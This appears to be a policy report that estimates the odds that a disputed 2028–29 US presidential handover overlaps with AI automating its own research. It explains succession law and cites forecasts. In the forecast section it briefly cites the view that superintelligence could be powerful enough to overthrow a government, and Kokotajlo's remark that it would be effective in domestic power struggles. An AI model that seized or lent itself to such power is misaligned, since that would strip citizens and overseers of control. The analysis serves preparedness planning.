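# Contested elections and political crises that coincide with major AI advances

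## What the question is and the terms it needs

In many democracies, the law sets the dates of elections and transfers of power years ahead. Advances in artificial intelligence follow no such schedule, so a major one may arrive while people disagree about who governs a country or how far that person's authority reaches. The United States matters most here because it hosts most of the leading AI laboratories and its presidential transitions are slow.

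Suppose the US presidential election on 7 November 2028 is very close in two states, both candidates declare victory, and the lawsuits run into December. In the second week of that month, a California laboratory finds that its newest, unreleased model can do the work of its best researchers without them. The managers expect the next model to come much sooner than the last one did, and one of them calls the White House. Who may now see the system, meaning inspect it and read its test results? Who may restrict it, for instance by forbidding the company to sell it or move it abroad? Who may use it, say to search an adversary's software for weaknesses? And who may order the company to stop?

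These questions would be hard even in a quiet year, and the disputed succession makes them harder this December. The outgoing president holds office until noon on 20 January 2029, and two people each expect to take over then. A company that receives an instruction on 15 December has to guess who will be judging its obedience five weeks later.

### The systems and the milestones

The laboratory's model is a *frontier system*, meaning one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it. Mythos, made by the American company Anthropic, is an example from 2026. In *The Next US Presidential Election Will Be About AI*, Gardels lists it among the models that worry people because they can find software vulnerabilities and so might enable mass cyberattacks. Few companies build such systems. GO-Science, the British government's science office,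 expects the market to stay highly concentrated towards 2030 in its planning scenarios, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), so the question of who controls frontier systems probably concerns only a few firms.

The laboratory's servers hold a file of *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with that file and enough computers can run the model, with or without the developer's consent. The Chinese firm DeepSeek publishes weights for anyone to download, and no government can recall those copies. The California laboratory keeps its weights private, so controlling its system means, first of all, controlling the weights file and the machines that can run it.

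A *capability milestone* is a defined level of AI ability whose arrival people can date at least roughly. GO-Science cites the evaluation group METR's measurements of the longest software tasks that frontier models complete on their own about half the time. The figure rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, so completing twelve-hour tasks about half the time is a milestone that can be dated to about February 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, proposes another milestone, the point at which AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Language models drafted most of the study's text under human review. Milestone dates are rough partly because companies test in private. A laboratory may pass a milestone weeks before any official hears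 of it, a delay that matters when a handover lasts only 74 days.

The December laboratory is more than halfway to *full automation of AI research*, the point at which AI can do the work of the best human AI researchers without them. This difference matters for control because people who still do a large part of the research can slow it by refusing to work, whereas fully automated research can continue without them as long as somebody keeps the computers running.

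*Superintelligence*, a further step, is AI that is better than the best humans at virtually every intellectual task. The last GO-Science scenario, Take-Off, comes close to this, with AI that outperforms human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The laboratory does not have superintelligence in December. A system can be excellent at AI research and still mediocre at diplomacy or law. But automated research might produce superintelligence soon afterwards. Forecasters disagree about how soon, but both candidates' advisers will have heard the argument.

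### Three kinds of crisis

The *handover* is the period from an election to the moment the new officeholder takes power. It lasts 74 days for the American presidency in 2028–29, and usually about one day in Britain after a clear result. A *claimant* is a person who asserts a right to a disputed office, as both candidates do in the December case.

A *contested succession* occurs when two or more people claim the same office, or the loser refuses to accept the result. The United States had one in 2000, when George W. Bush and Al Gore fought over Florida's votes for five weeks. It ended because Gore accepted the Supreme Court's ruling for Bush. For that reason, the legal scholars Jack Balkin and Sanford Levinson do not count it as a constitutional crisis, and in *What is a constitutional crisis?*, Blackman (2017) agrees.

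A contested succession doesn't change the powers of the office, so an agency head or a laboratory's lawyer can still look up what a president may order, but not whose order will count. The outgoing president's instructions remain valid until 20 January, but whoever receives them knows that one of the claimants may soon reverse them and may remember who complied. If nobody has settled the dispute by then, two people may send instructions to the same company. Delay is likely to look like the safest course, but it leaves the AI system with whoever already has it.

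A *constitutional crisis* is a conflict between branches of government that the accepted rules do not settle, or in which one side refuses to obey the settlement. Suppose nobody doubts who is president, but the president orders the company to hand its model weights to the military, a federal court forbids it, and the president tells the company to go ahead anyway. The company has to choose between two branches of government, rather than between two people as in a contested succession.

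In *A Typology of Constitutional Crises* (2023), the political scientist Keith Whittington distinguishes crises of operation from crises of fidelity. In a crisis of operation, officials follow the rules but reach contradictory answers, or no answer. A working constitution should let people determine "who is in charge and whose orders have to be obeyed", but in this kind of crisis they can't. In a crisis of fidelity, the rules are clear enough, but somebody powerful refuses to follow them. No outside force compels obedience, so a judge can only issue an opinion and hope that other officials act on it. The order to hand over the weights in defiance of the court would be a crisis of fidelity.

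Crises of operation also have a practical form, in which a government cannot take a step that most people think necessary. One of Whittington's examples concerns a change in technology. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Representative Brian Baird warned that a weapon of mass destruction could kill most of Congress and leave the country without a working legislature for months, because only special elections can fill House seats. Baird proposed an amendment allowing temporary replacements, but it was not adopted. An AI advance could expose a similar gap if the laboratory needed an answer within weeks and no law specified who should give it.

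Scholars often use the term "constitutional crisis" more broadly. Whittington means any realistic threat of a breakdown in the constitutional order, which includes some contested successions. Balkin (2022), in *January 6th as constitutional crisis*, holds that a disagreement about the constitution is not a crisis while a peaceful way to resolve it remains, but that a reasonable fear of imminent failure is enough to make one. His example is the plan by Donald Trump's lawyer John Eastman for Vice President Mike Pence to refuse to count certain electoral votes in January 2021. Balkin argues that if Trump and Joe Biden had each accused the other of stealing the election, people could reasonably have feared a power vacuum, violence or military intervention. A contested succession can therefore turn into a constitutional crisis within a day. The distinction is still useful because a dispute about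 who holds an office leaves a laboratory with different problems from a dispute about the office's powers.

*Mass unrest* means strikes, riots or protests large enough to stop a government or an economy from working normally. It can occur without any dispute about who holds office or what the office may do. Its effect on AI is mostly physical. A data centre depends on electricity, technicians and passable roads, all of which a general strike can disrupt in ways that a lawsuit does not. Unrest also takes up officials' attention, and it may give a president grounds for invoking emergency powers that then extend to AI companies. Some public anger is already directed at data centres. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) reports that 41 local and state ballot measures in the November 2026 midterm elections dealt with data centres, and that voters chose to halt, pause or ban construction in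 all but one of them. These votes were orderly, but they suggest that unrest might also target data centres.

Real crises mix these kinds. In Yugoslavia in 2000, President Slobodan Milošević refused to concede an election, which Whittington treats as a plain constitutional crisis. A general strike paralysed the country and a crowd stormed the parliament building. Milošević stepped down a few weeks after the vote, once the army and the constitutional court had recognised the opposition leader as the winner. The crisis was therefore settled partly by the people who carry out orders, when they decided whose orders to follow. A laboratory with a frontier AI system could face a similar decision, with far less experience than the army had.

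The AI advance may also influence the crisis. On Whittington's account, an impasse becomes a crisis only when politicians decide that they cannot tolerate it. Norms usually hold them back, including the belief that over the long run they do better by accepting a defeat than by abandoning the rules. That belief makes sense only if they will have later chances to win. A claimant who thinks that the next four years will settle who controls superintelligence has less reason to concede and try again in 2032. No one knows how many politicians would reason this way, but the possibility is a reason not to treat the two events as independent.

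### Timing as a scenario variable

The December case is a *scenario*, a plausible and internally consistent account of how the future might go. A *forecast* gives the probability of an event, such as a 20 per cent chance that a laboratory fully automates its research before 2029, whereas a scenario does not. The IPCC (2023), the United Nations' panel on climate science, describes scenarios as "neither predictions nor forecasts", and GO-Science treats the likelihood of its scenarios as outside the scope of its work.

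The usual defence of this practice comes from military planning. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on the odds. But scenario workshops consider a limited number of factors and end with three to five stories, so they leave out some futures, and whoever picks the factors largely decides which ones planners will see. According to *Polyscene* (2026), a paper on automating the process, the evidence that scenarios correct tunnel vision is mixed.

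Those factors are *scenario variables*, features of the future that the writers set to different values to see what changes. For its first set of AI scenarios, made in 2023, GO-Science chose five variables and gave each two extreme outcomes, which yields 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the final five. The 2026 edition has six variables: capability, access to models, security, adoption, the displacement of workers, and cooperation between countries. None of them is an election or a domestic political crisis. Adding a seventh variable for whether the government is settled or disputed would double the number of combinations, which may be one reason planners leave it out.

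Treating timing as a scenario variable means holding one of the two events fixed and moving the other. If the laboratory's discovery stays in December 2028 but the vote takes place a year earlier, the same model arrives under a president who has been in office for almost eleven months, with a staff in place and no rival claimant. This isolates the effect of the political moment, because the technology is identical. Keeping the real election calendar and moving the discovery to September 2028 or March 2029 shows what depends on the laboratory's speed.

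In the United States, people could readily carry out only the second exercise. Federal law sets the November date and the Constitution sets the January one, while a company can hurry, pause or postpone its work. In Britain, where a prime minister can call an early election, both dates can move. Both exercises are simplifications, because a coming election may itself change how fast a laboratory works or when it announces a result. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes a related criticism of much writing on AI risk, which plots the technology first and adds its social effects later. It argues that public awareness of what AI might do feeds back into decisions, so writers should model social and technical change together, as paths that fork.

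A fork of this kind is a *branch*, a point where a scenario splits into two or more versions of the story. AI 2027, for example, has two endings. In the December case, an obvious branch is the day the Supreme Court rules. The losing candidate concedes that evening in one version, and in another calls the ruling illegitimate and keeps naming a cabinet.

### Disinformation and the "AI election"

Most discussion of AI and elections has been about AI-made disinformation in campaigns, such as fake videos and automated propaganda. Looking back a year later, Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *How AI Could Drive the 2026 Midterm Elections*, called the widespread fear of such manipulation in 2024 "rather quaint", given that the president was by then posting AI-generated images of himself on official accounts. This report treats AI systems as something people want to control, rather than as a tool for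 influencing voters. A near-tie could leave two claimants even after a campaign without fakes, and a campaign full of fakes could still end in a clear result and an orderly handover. However, convincing fakes about the count could help cause a disputed result.

People now discuss the arrival of powerful AI and the 2028 election as one subject. Axios' *Everything converges in 2028*, a May 2026 briefing for company executives, predicts that political fragmentation and "superintelligent AI" will hit at the same time. In *2028*, a November 2026 essay, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, calls AI the number-one issue of the campaign and compares the moment to Franklin Roosevelt's election in 1932 (Lehane, 2026). Both pieces treat AI as something for candidates to argue about and voters to judge.

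Neither Axios nor Lehane discusses a disputed result. Axios comes close, since it expects a few hundred thousand votes in a handful of states to decide the presidency again, but it then moves on to misinformation and jobs. Lehane asks the candidates five questions, which Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI’s policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028*, lists as covering safety and human control, taxes, children and jobs, affordability, and competition with China. Cash (2026), in *All Hail the Superior Intelligence?*, asks who gets to govern AI and objects to Trump's apparent belief that it should be the president alone. Cash is concerned with how much power one president should have over AI, and takes for granted that everyone knows who the president is.

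## How likely it is that a disputed handover and a major AI advance overlap

Most of the political dates are already public, so the estimate can start there.

### The political calendar

France votes first, with the first round of its presidential election in April 2027 and a run-off two weeks later if nobody wins a majority. The constitution bars Emmanuel Macron from a third consecutive term, and he leaves office in mid-May. France matters to frontier AI mainly because Mistral, Europe's best-known developer of large models, is based there.

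The Chinese Communist Party is due to hold its 21st congress in the autumn of 2027, though it usually announces the exact dates only weeks ahead. The congress renews the party's leadership every five years, and China's legislature fills the state offices the following March. Neither process is an open election, and a dispute over who should succeed Xi Jinping would probably stay hidden until one side had won.

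Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, is due to elect a president in January 2028. The winner takes office on 20 May, so the handover lasts about four months, longer than the American one.

In the United States, the parties will hold primaries from early 2028 until June and conventions in the summer. Under federal law, the election falls on 7 November 2028. The Twentieth Amendment ends the outgoing president's term at noon on 20 January 2029. The Twenty-second Amendment bars Donald Trump from being elected a third time, so a handover will almost certainly take place whichever party wins.

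### When forecasters expect the advance

The shortest prominent forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human team without any AI, which is very close to full automation of AI research. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, in effect superintelligence, arrives before 2028. If both milestones arrive by then, they will fall in Trump's current term, before anyone has voted for his successor.

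The main evidence from Lifland and colleagues concerns a single company, Anthropic. METR estimated that the company now makes AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at less than 4 per cent.

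They then extended the trend in several ways. Their main model, restricted to the runs that match METR's estimate for November, gives a median of February 2027, meaning that they think the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived by then. A straight-line extrapolation of "research taste", an AI's skill at choosing what to investigate, gives July or September 2027. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated suggest late 2027, and self-reports of how much AI speeds up people's work suggest mid-2028. All these dates precede the US election. However, several of the methods rely on evidence from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. The forecasters also say that they published the post in a hurry and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt that any would change the main conclusion.

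Forecasts of this kind change a lot. When Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published an interview recorded in late July with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's authors, his median forecast for full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, in the middle of the handover. In the interview, Rodriguez referred to a choice about slowing AI down that "a president has in 2028 or 2029". A new president takes office on January 20, 2029, so that choice could fall to either the outgoing or the incoming president.

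Four months earlier, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median for an easier milestone, the automation of coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. His older forecasts shifted more. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, his median fell from about 2070 in 2018 to 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by November 2020 and 2027 at the end of 2022, although the milestone varied slightly.

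The project has also compared actual progress with its own scenario. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the period from automated coding to superintelligence, which AI 2027 places within 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 and include the entire US handover. By July, a preliminary analysis had raised the figure to about 75 per cent, which would end the period around December 2028, counting from the scenario's publication in April 2025. In November, Lifland and colleagues judged the AI-driven acceleration to be five months ahead of the scenario. Within a year, the same group has given reasons to expect the advance after the handover, during it and well before it.

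Other readers of the METR report disagree about what it implies. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the update is in the right direction but too large. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, and would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. That suggests a median in 2028, probably still under Trump. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano is more worried about the near term. He sees a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most, and the best experts in every field by 2030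 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). The later milestone could fall under either this president or the next.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a much longer wait. In a conversation with Kokotajlo hosted by Patel (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026), he gave a median of 2040 for full automation, which would fall in the term of the president elected in 2036. Their main disagreement is about whether better AI can keep improving AI research when the supply of chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed. If it can, years of progress might fit into months. Erdil thinks the evidence for this loop is too thin, but he still gives a substantial chance, about 20 per cent, that it produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, during the current presidential term. Kokotajlo puts the same chance above 50 per cent.

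In the broadest survey, from late 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would outperform humans at every task. Their combined answer gave an even chance by 2047, during the term of the president elected in 2044. That date may be too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that AI experts had underestimated progress, and that the public and superforecasters (people with the best records in predicting geopolitical events) had underestimated it even more. Company leaders had slightly overestimated it, and what they promised within six months tended to take six to eighteen. If a one-year forecast made today is delayed in the same proportion, the predicted advance would arrive between December 2027 and December 2029. The US handover falls near the middle of that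 range.

### How often people dispute presidential elections

The United States has held sixty presidential elections since 1788, and five stand out as disputed, for different reasons. In 1800 Thomas Jefferson and his running mate, Aaron Burr, tied in the Electoral College, and the House of Representatives needed 36 ballots to choose Jefferson. In 1824 nobody won a majority, and the House chose John Quincy Adams over Andrew Jackson, who had more electoral votes. Jackson's supporters alleged a corrupt bargain, but Jackson did not keep claiming the office, so 1824 was an inconclusive election rather than a contested succession.

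The 1876 election was a clear case of a contested succession. Three southern states sent rival sets of returns and one Oregon elector was disputed, leaving twenty electoral votes unresolved, enough to decide between Rutherford Hayes and Samuel Tilden. Congress declared Hayes the winner two days before the inauguration. In 2000 the parties disputed the count in a single state. In 2020 the count was clear and the courts upheld it, but Trump refused to accept defeat and his supporters attacked the Capitol.

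Five disputes in sixty elections is a rate of 8 per cent. If we count only the disputes that left the winner unknown until the last weeks before the inauguration (1800, 1824 and 1876), the rate is 5 per cent. If we count only elections since 2000, it is two in seven, or 29 per cent. These samples are so small that, by the standard exact method, five in sixty is compatible with a true rate of 3 to 18 per cent, and two in seven with a rate of 4 to 71 per cent. The estimate therefore depends more on the definition and period chosen than on any later calculation.

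International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that studies democracy, reported in 2024 that a losing candidate or party had publicly rejected the result in almost one in five elections worldwide since 2020. The count includes minor parties with no chance of winning office, and losers who were right that the government had cheated. Most of the disputes did not leave a country with two people claiming the presidency, so the figure probably overstates how often successions are contested, even though it falls within the American range.

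### Combining the two estimates

The simplest estimate of an overlap multiplies the two chances:

P(overlap) = P(dispute) × [F(b) − F(a)]

- P(overlap) is the probability that the milestone arrives during a disputed handover.
- P(dispute) is the probability that the handover in question is disputed.
- a and b are the dates on which the window opens and closes, here 7 November 2028 and 20 January 2029.
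- F(t) is the cumulative probability that the milestone has arrived by date t, so F(b) − F(a) is the chance that it arrives inside the window.

The formula assumes that the two events are independent, so learning that the milestone had arrived in the window would not change the estimated chance of a dispute. It also assumes that a dispute lasts the whole handover. The Florida dispute of 2000 lasted only about half of the handover, and counting only those weeks would roughly halve the result.

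Suppose, purely for illustration, that the milestone has an 80 per cent chance of arriving in the four years from 2027 to 2030, spread evenly over the 1,461 days, and that the chance of a dispute is 20 per cent. The chance that the milestone arrives in the 74-day window is then 0.80 × 74/1,461, or about 4 per cent. Multiplying by 0.20 gives a chance of overlap of about 0.8 per cent. If the window is one year, the milestone has a 20 per cent chance of arriving in it, and the chance of overlap is about 4 per cent.

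The wider window is often more sensible, because an AI advance may take months to unfold. Mowshowitz points out that self-improving AI research does not begin at a single moment. Suppose, again for illustration, that a year passes between full automation of AI research and superintelligence. Part of that year will overlap with the handover if automation comes any time from 365 days before the vote until the inauguration. The window is then 365 + 74 = 439 days, and the same illustrative inputs give a probability of 4.8 per cent.

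Published forecasts can replace the made-up 80 per cent, but a median does not determine the whole curve F. One simple choice is to assume that the milestone has the same chance of arriving on each day until it arrives, which gives F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m). Here t is the number of days from 5 December 2026, and m is the number of days to the median. In his conversation with Erdil, Kokotajlo said full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not in 2027, so his median is close to the end of that year and m is 391. The handover runs from day 703 to day 777. F rises from 0.7124 to 0.7478 over those days, so the chance that the milestone arrives during the handover is about 3.5 per cent. Multiplying this by a 20 per cent chance of a dispute gives a 0.7 per cent chance of an overlap.

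The table repeats the calculation for four medians. It uses the middle of the year where a forecaster named only a year. The 20 per cent dispute rate and the shape of the curve are assumptions. The last two rows concern broader milestones than the first two.

| Median | Milestone arrives in the 74 days | Overlap, 74-day window | Overlap, advance lasting a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 (Kokotajlo, November) | 3.5% | 0.7% | 5.9% |
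| End of 2028 (Kokotajlo, July) | 3.4% | 0.7% | 4.9% |
| 2040 (Erdil) | 0.9% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| 2047 (AI Impacts survey) | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

Moving the median from 2027 to 2028 barely changes the 74-day figure, because this curve spreads the probability widely. A more confident forecaster, with a bell curve centred on the end of 2028 and a standard deviation of six months, would put 16 per cent of the probability inside the handover and get an overlap of about 3 per cent. Someone nearly certain of 2027 would put almost no probability on the 74 days. The curve is also too smooth to represent the view of Erdil, who gives a 20 per cent chance of a fast advance before 2029 and otherwise expects a long wait. If that 20 per cent is spread evenly up to the end of 2028, which includes only 54 of the 74 days, the overlap is about 0.3 per cent, compared with 0.2 per cent in the table.

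The chance of an overlap is also proportional to the dispute rate. For the forecast in the first row, the historical rate of 8 per cent gives a 0.3 per cent chance of an overlap, and the recent rate of 29 per cent gives 1 per cent. The chance of the narrow overlap seems to be between 0.1 per cent and a few per cent, and several times higher if the advance is drawn out.

### Why the two events may not be independent

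Without the independence assumption, the probability of an overlap is F(b) − F(a) multiplied by the chance of a dispute *given that* the milestone arrives in the window. If an advance doubled the risk of a dispute, the illustrative 0.8 per cent would become 1.6 per cent. Even if an advance made a dispute certain, the probability of an overlap could not exceed 4 per cent, the chance that the milestone arrives in those 74 days.

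Job losses could link AI progress to a disputed election. If AI puts many people out of work before November 2028, anger about it could make the campaign more bitter and the loser's supporters readier to believe that the vote was stolen. AI has already entered electoral politics through the ballot measures on data centres and, according to the State of AI Report, the primaries that critics of data centres won in 2026. However, Narayanan (2026) argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. If that is right, the link would operate over years rather than weeks, and an advance in December 2028 would not itself bring unemployed crowds onto the streets in January. Job losses from earlier systems might, and they would also be a sign that AI was progressing quickly, which would make a milestone that winter more likely.

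The other link is deliberate timing. A company may want to release a model before the vote, while it knows which officials it is dealing with, or may hold it back until the result is certain. Either choice changes when the public finds out, but not when the laboratory reaches the milestone, which is the date F describes. Governments can change the date of the milestone itself by ordering or negotiating a slowdown. The forecast by Lifland and colleagues explicitly excludes a substantial slowdown, though they urgently call for one. A pause that began in 2027 and lapsed under a new president could delay the milestone from the handover to the spring of 2029, whereas a shorter pause could move a milestone due in 2027 into the handover.

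The advance may also make a losing candidate less willing to concede, since the office would be worth more. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that nuclear weapons are of little use in domestic political struggles, while superintelligence would be extremely effective. But the candidates would have to know about the advance, and they may not if a laboratory keeps it secret. On balance, the links between the two events seem more likely to raise the chance of an overlap than to lower it, but nobody has measured any of them.

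### Is the overlap too improbable to plan for?

A sceptic could accept all of these numbers and still conclude that officials should spend their time on something else. Two uncertain events have to coincide, and a vivid story makes that seem more likely than it is. Each added detail, such as a California laboratory or a discovery in the second week of December, makes the story less likely. The sceptic is right that officials should not prepare in great detail for one particular story.

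The low chance of an overlap is a less convincing argument against preparing at all. Governments routinely plan for events with a chance of about 1 per cent. In the United States, for example, people with federally backed mortgages must buy flood insurance if their house is in an area with at least a 1 per cent chance of flooding in any year. The case for preparing depends on the probability multiplied by the loss, and the loss here could include control of the most powerful technology. Someone who thinks AI will never carry such stakes can reasonably reject this comparison, but they would be disagreeing about AI rather than about the chance of an overlap.

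A major AI advance could also coincide with other kinds of political disruption. Many of the same difficulties would arise in an orderly handover, when the outgoing officials are leaving and the new ones have no access yet. The chance of a milestone during the 74 days, whether or not the result is disputed, is about 4 per cent on the illustrative inputs and 3.5 per cent on Kokotajlo's November forecast. Constitutional crises and mass unrest have no fixed dates. If the country spent 5 per cent of the years 2027 to 2030 in a serious crisis of that sort, again an invented figure, a milestone with an 80 per cent chance of arriving in those years would have a 4 per cent chance of arriving during such a crisis.

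A chance of this size would hardly justify rewriting the rules of succession for the sake of AI. It could justify modest measures that would also be useful in a year without a crisis, such as deciding in advance which officials a laboratory should inform and who takes over from them on inauguration day. Mowshowitz proposes that AI plans in general should not assume more time than a 2027 arrival would leave, and should not fail if the decisive events come later. The same test fits here.

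## How a disputed US presidential election is settled, step by step

Anyone preparing for such a handover needs to know who holds the presidency on each day of it. That is clearer than it was in 2020 because Congress rewrote much of the procedure in December 2022. The next election will follow these steps under the current rules.

| Date | Step | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 7 November 2028 | Election day | Voters |
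| 13 December 2028 | Deadline for certifying each state's result | Governors, subject to the courts |
| 19 December 2028 | Electors vote in their own states | 538 electors |
| 6 January 2029 | Congress counts the electors' votes | House and Senate |
| 20 January 2029, noon | Old term ends | Nobody; it ends automatically |

### From the vote to the electors

Americans vote for electors, who then vote for the president. A candidate needs 270 of the 538 electors to win. All but two states give all their electors to the statewide winner, so a few thousand disputed ballots in one large state can decide the presidency.

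The old rules left a losing party several ways to exploit such a dispute. Four months before the 2020 election, Baer (2020) imagined one in *How Trump Could Refuse to Go*. In this scenario, Republican legislatures in Arizona and Florida disregard Biden's victories and appoint electors for Trump, Wisconsin produces two rival sets of electors, and Republicans in the House of Representatives declare Trump the winner. Baer, a former US ambassador, thought this "pretty unlikely, even nigh impossible", but the Electoral Count Act of 1887 was vague enough to make it conceivable.

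Its replacement, the *Electoral Count Reform Act of 2022*, mostly closes that route. States must appoint their electors on election day, under laws passed before that day, so a legislature can't change the method after seeing the result. A state may extend voting only for "extraordinary and catastrophic" events, and only if an earlier state law allows it.

After the count and any recount, the governor signs a certificate naming the state's electors. The deadline is six days before the electors meet, or 36 days after the vote in 2028. This step fails if the governor misses the deadline, refuses to sign or certifies the wrong candidate. The losing candidate can then sue before a panel of three federal judges and appeal directly to the Supreme Court, on a schedule meant to end by 18 December. If a state or federal court orders a new certificate before the electors meet, it replaces the governor's.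 Nobody had used the fast federal procedure by December 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Joint Session of Congress for Counting Electoral Votes for President* (2024). The procedure would not help if a governor ignored the judges, though another court might order a different official to sign.

A faster process leaves less time to correct errors. In 1960 Hawaii first certified Richard Nixon's electors, and a recount that ended in late December then gave the state to John F. Kennedy. Both sets of electors had voted on the proper day, and Congress accepted the Kennedy votes on a certificate dated 4 January. A correction that late would probably fail under the 2022 rules, which recognise new certificates only if a court has ordered them before the electors meet.

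The electors' vote is usually a formality. The Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that states may punish or replace electors who break their pledge, although not every state does. The company that receives an instruction on 15 December 2028 would be acting between the governors' deadline and this vote. The governors should have issued their certificates by then, but a court could still replace one.

### The count in Congress

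The new Congress takes office on 3 January and meets in joint session on 6 January to count the electoral votes. In 2029 that is a Saturday, and Congress may choose another day. The U.S. Code's *Counting electoral votes in Congress* (2022) lists five times it did so between 1985 and 2013. The vice president presides, even if he or she is a candidate. Nixon announced his own defeat in 1961, as did Gore in 2001. The 2022 Act expressly denies the presiding officer any power to settle disputes over electors, which rules out Eastman's plan for Pence.

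Members of Congress can still object to a state's votes. Until 2022 an objection needed the signatures of one representative and one senator. It now needs those of a fifth of each chamber, normally 87 representatives and 20 senators. In 2021, 138 representatives voted to reject Pennsylvania's electors, but only seven senators did, too few to start a debate under the new rule. Rejecting any vote also takes a majority in both houses.

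The Act allows an objection only if the state did not lawfully certify its electors or if an elector's vote was not "regularly given". Which ground Congress chooses can decide the election. For example, one candidate might have 265 electoral votes and the other 254 after Congress throws out Pennsylvania's 19. If Congress rejects them for unlawful certification, the total falls to 519, a majority is 260, and the candidate with 265 wins. If it rejects them as not regularly given, a majority is still 270 and neither candidate wins. The Act does not define "regularly given". The Congressional Research Service cites legal scholars who limit it to problems that arise after a state has appointed its electors, such as a vote cast under duress, but a majority in both houses could ignore that limit.

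It would be hard for opponents to delay the count until the inauguration two weeks later through objections alone. Each house can debate each state for at most two hours, and the two houses debate at the same time. Debating all fifty states and the District of Columbia would therefore take at most 102 hours plus voting time, and neither house may take a recess after the fifth day. A House that cannot elect a Speaker is a more realistic cause of delay. In January 2023, members needed fifteen ballots to elect one and finished on the 7th, a day after the date when Congress would count electoral votes following a presidential election.

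### If nobody has a majority

A tie at 269, a strong third candidate or rejected votes could leave nobody with a majority. The House then chooses the president from the top three candidates in a *contingent election*. Each state has one vote, whatever its population, and a candidate needs 26. A delegation that splits evenly casts no vote for either side, so the House can deadlock even with two candidates. The Senate separately chooses the vice president from the top two candidates for that office, and the winner needs 51 votes.

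The Congressional Research Service's *Contingent Election of the President and Vice President by Congress* (2020) shows how slowly the House can choose a president. In February 1801, under an earlier version of the rules, Jefferson had eight of the sixteen states, Burr had six and two were split. Thirty-five ballots over six days gave the same result, while some of Jefferson's supporters threatened to take up arms. The deadlock ended when a Vermont congressman who had backed Burr cast a blank ballot. The House has chosen a president only once since then, in 1825, and the procedures it used that year would not bind members in 2029.

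The Senate vote is easier to win, but a minority may be able to block it. The Constitution requires two-thirds of all senators to be present, so 34 could block the vote by staying away, unless their colleagues compelled them to attend.

### Who is president at 12:01 on 20 January?

The outgoing president's term ends at noon on January 20, even if the count is unfinished, a lawsuit is pending, or nobody is ready to take over. Who takes over depends on how far Congress has got in settling the election.

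If Congress has declared a winner by noon on January 20, that person becomes president, even if the loser still claims the office. If it has chosen a vice president but no president, the Twentieth Amendment has the vice president-elect act as president until the House chooses one. If it has chosen neither, the Presidential Succession Act of 1947 has the Speaker of the House act as president, after resigning from the House. Anyone taking over must swear the oath before using the powers of the office.

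If there is no Speaker, or the Speaker declines, the job passes to the president pro tempore of the Senate, usually the longest-serving senator of the majority party. The cabinet secretaries follow in a fixed order, starting with the secretary of state. A secretary from the outgoing cabinet could therefore become acting president, though a newly elected Speaker could take over. An acting president has the full powers of the office, including those over AI companies. In a disputed election, the acting president keeps those powers only until a president or vice president qualifies.

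The weakest part of this arrangement is the legal status of the Speaker. The Constitution lets Congress name an "Officer" to act as president, and the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Continuity of Government* notes that some authorities, including James Madison, took the word to exclude members of Congress. If they were right, the secretary of state should take over. Neale (2020), in *Presidential Succession*, raises the same doubt and asks whether a Speaker from the other party would overturn the voters' choice. The Bipartisan Policy Center is also cautious about whether an unresolved election counts as a "failure to qualify", the wording that triggers the 1947 Act. The Congressional Research Service assumes that it does. The Speaker and the secretary of state could therefore join the two candidates in claiming the presidency's powers, each with a respectable legal argument.

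So far the losing side has always given way. Stanford historian Jonathan Gienapp said in *Past contested elections resolved in ways that might not work now* (Stanford News, 2020) that the country had never had two people claiming to be president at once, and that its safeguards were more political than constitutional. In 1877 a special commission of senators, representatives and judges voted eight to seven to give Hayes every disputed elector. The Democrats accepted the ruling in exchange for the withdrawal of the last federal troops from the South, which let white southerners strip Black Americans of their rights. The Electoral Count Reform Act settles many of the legal questions that were open in 1877, but it cannot make the losing side accept the result.

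### Briefings, money and access to agencies

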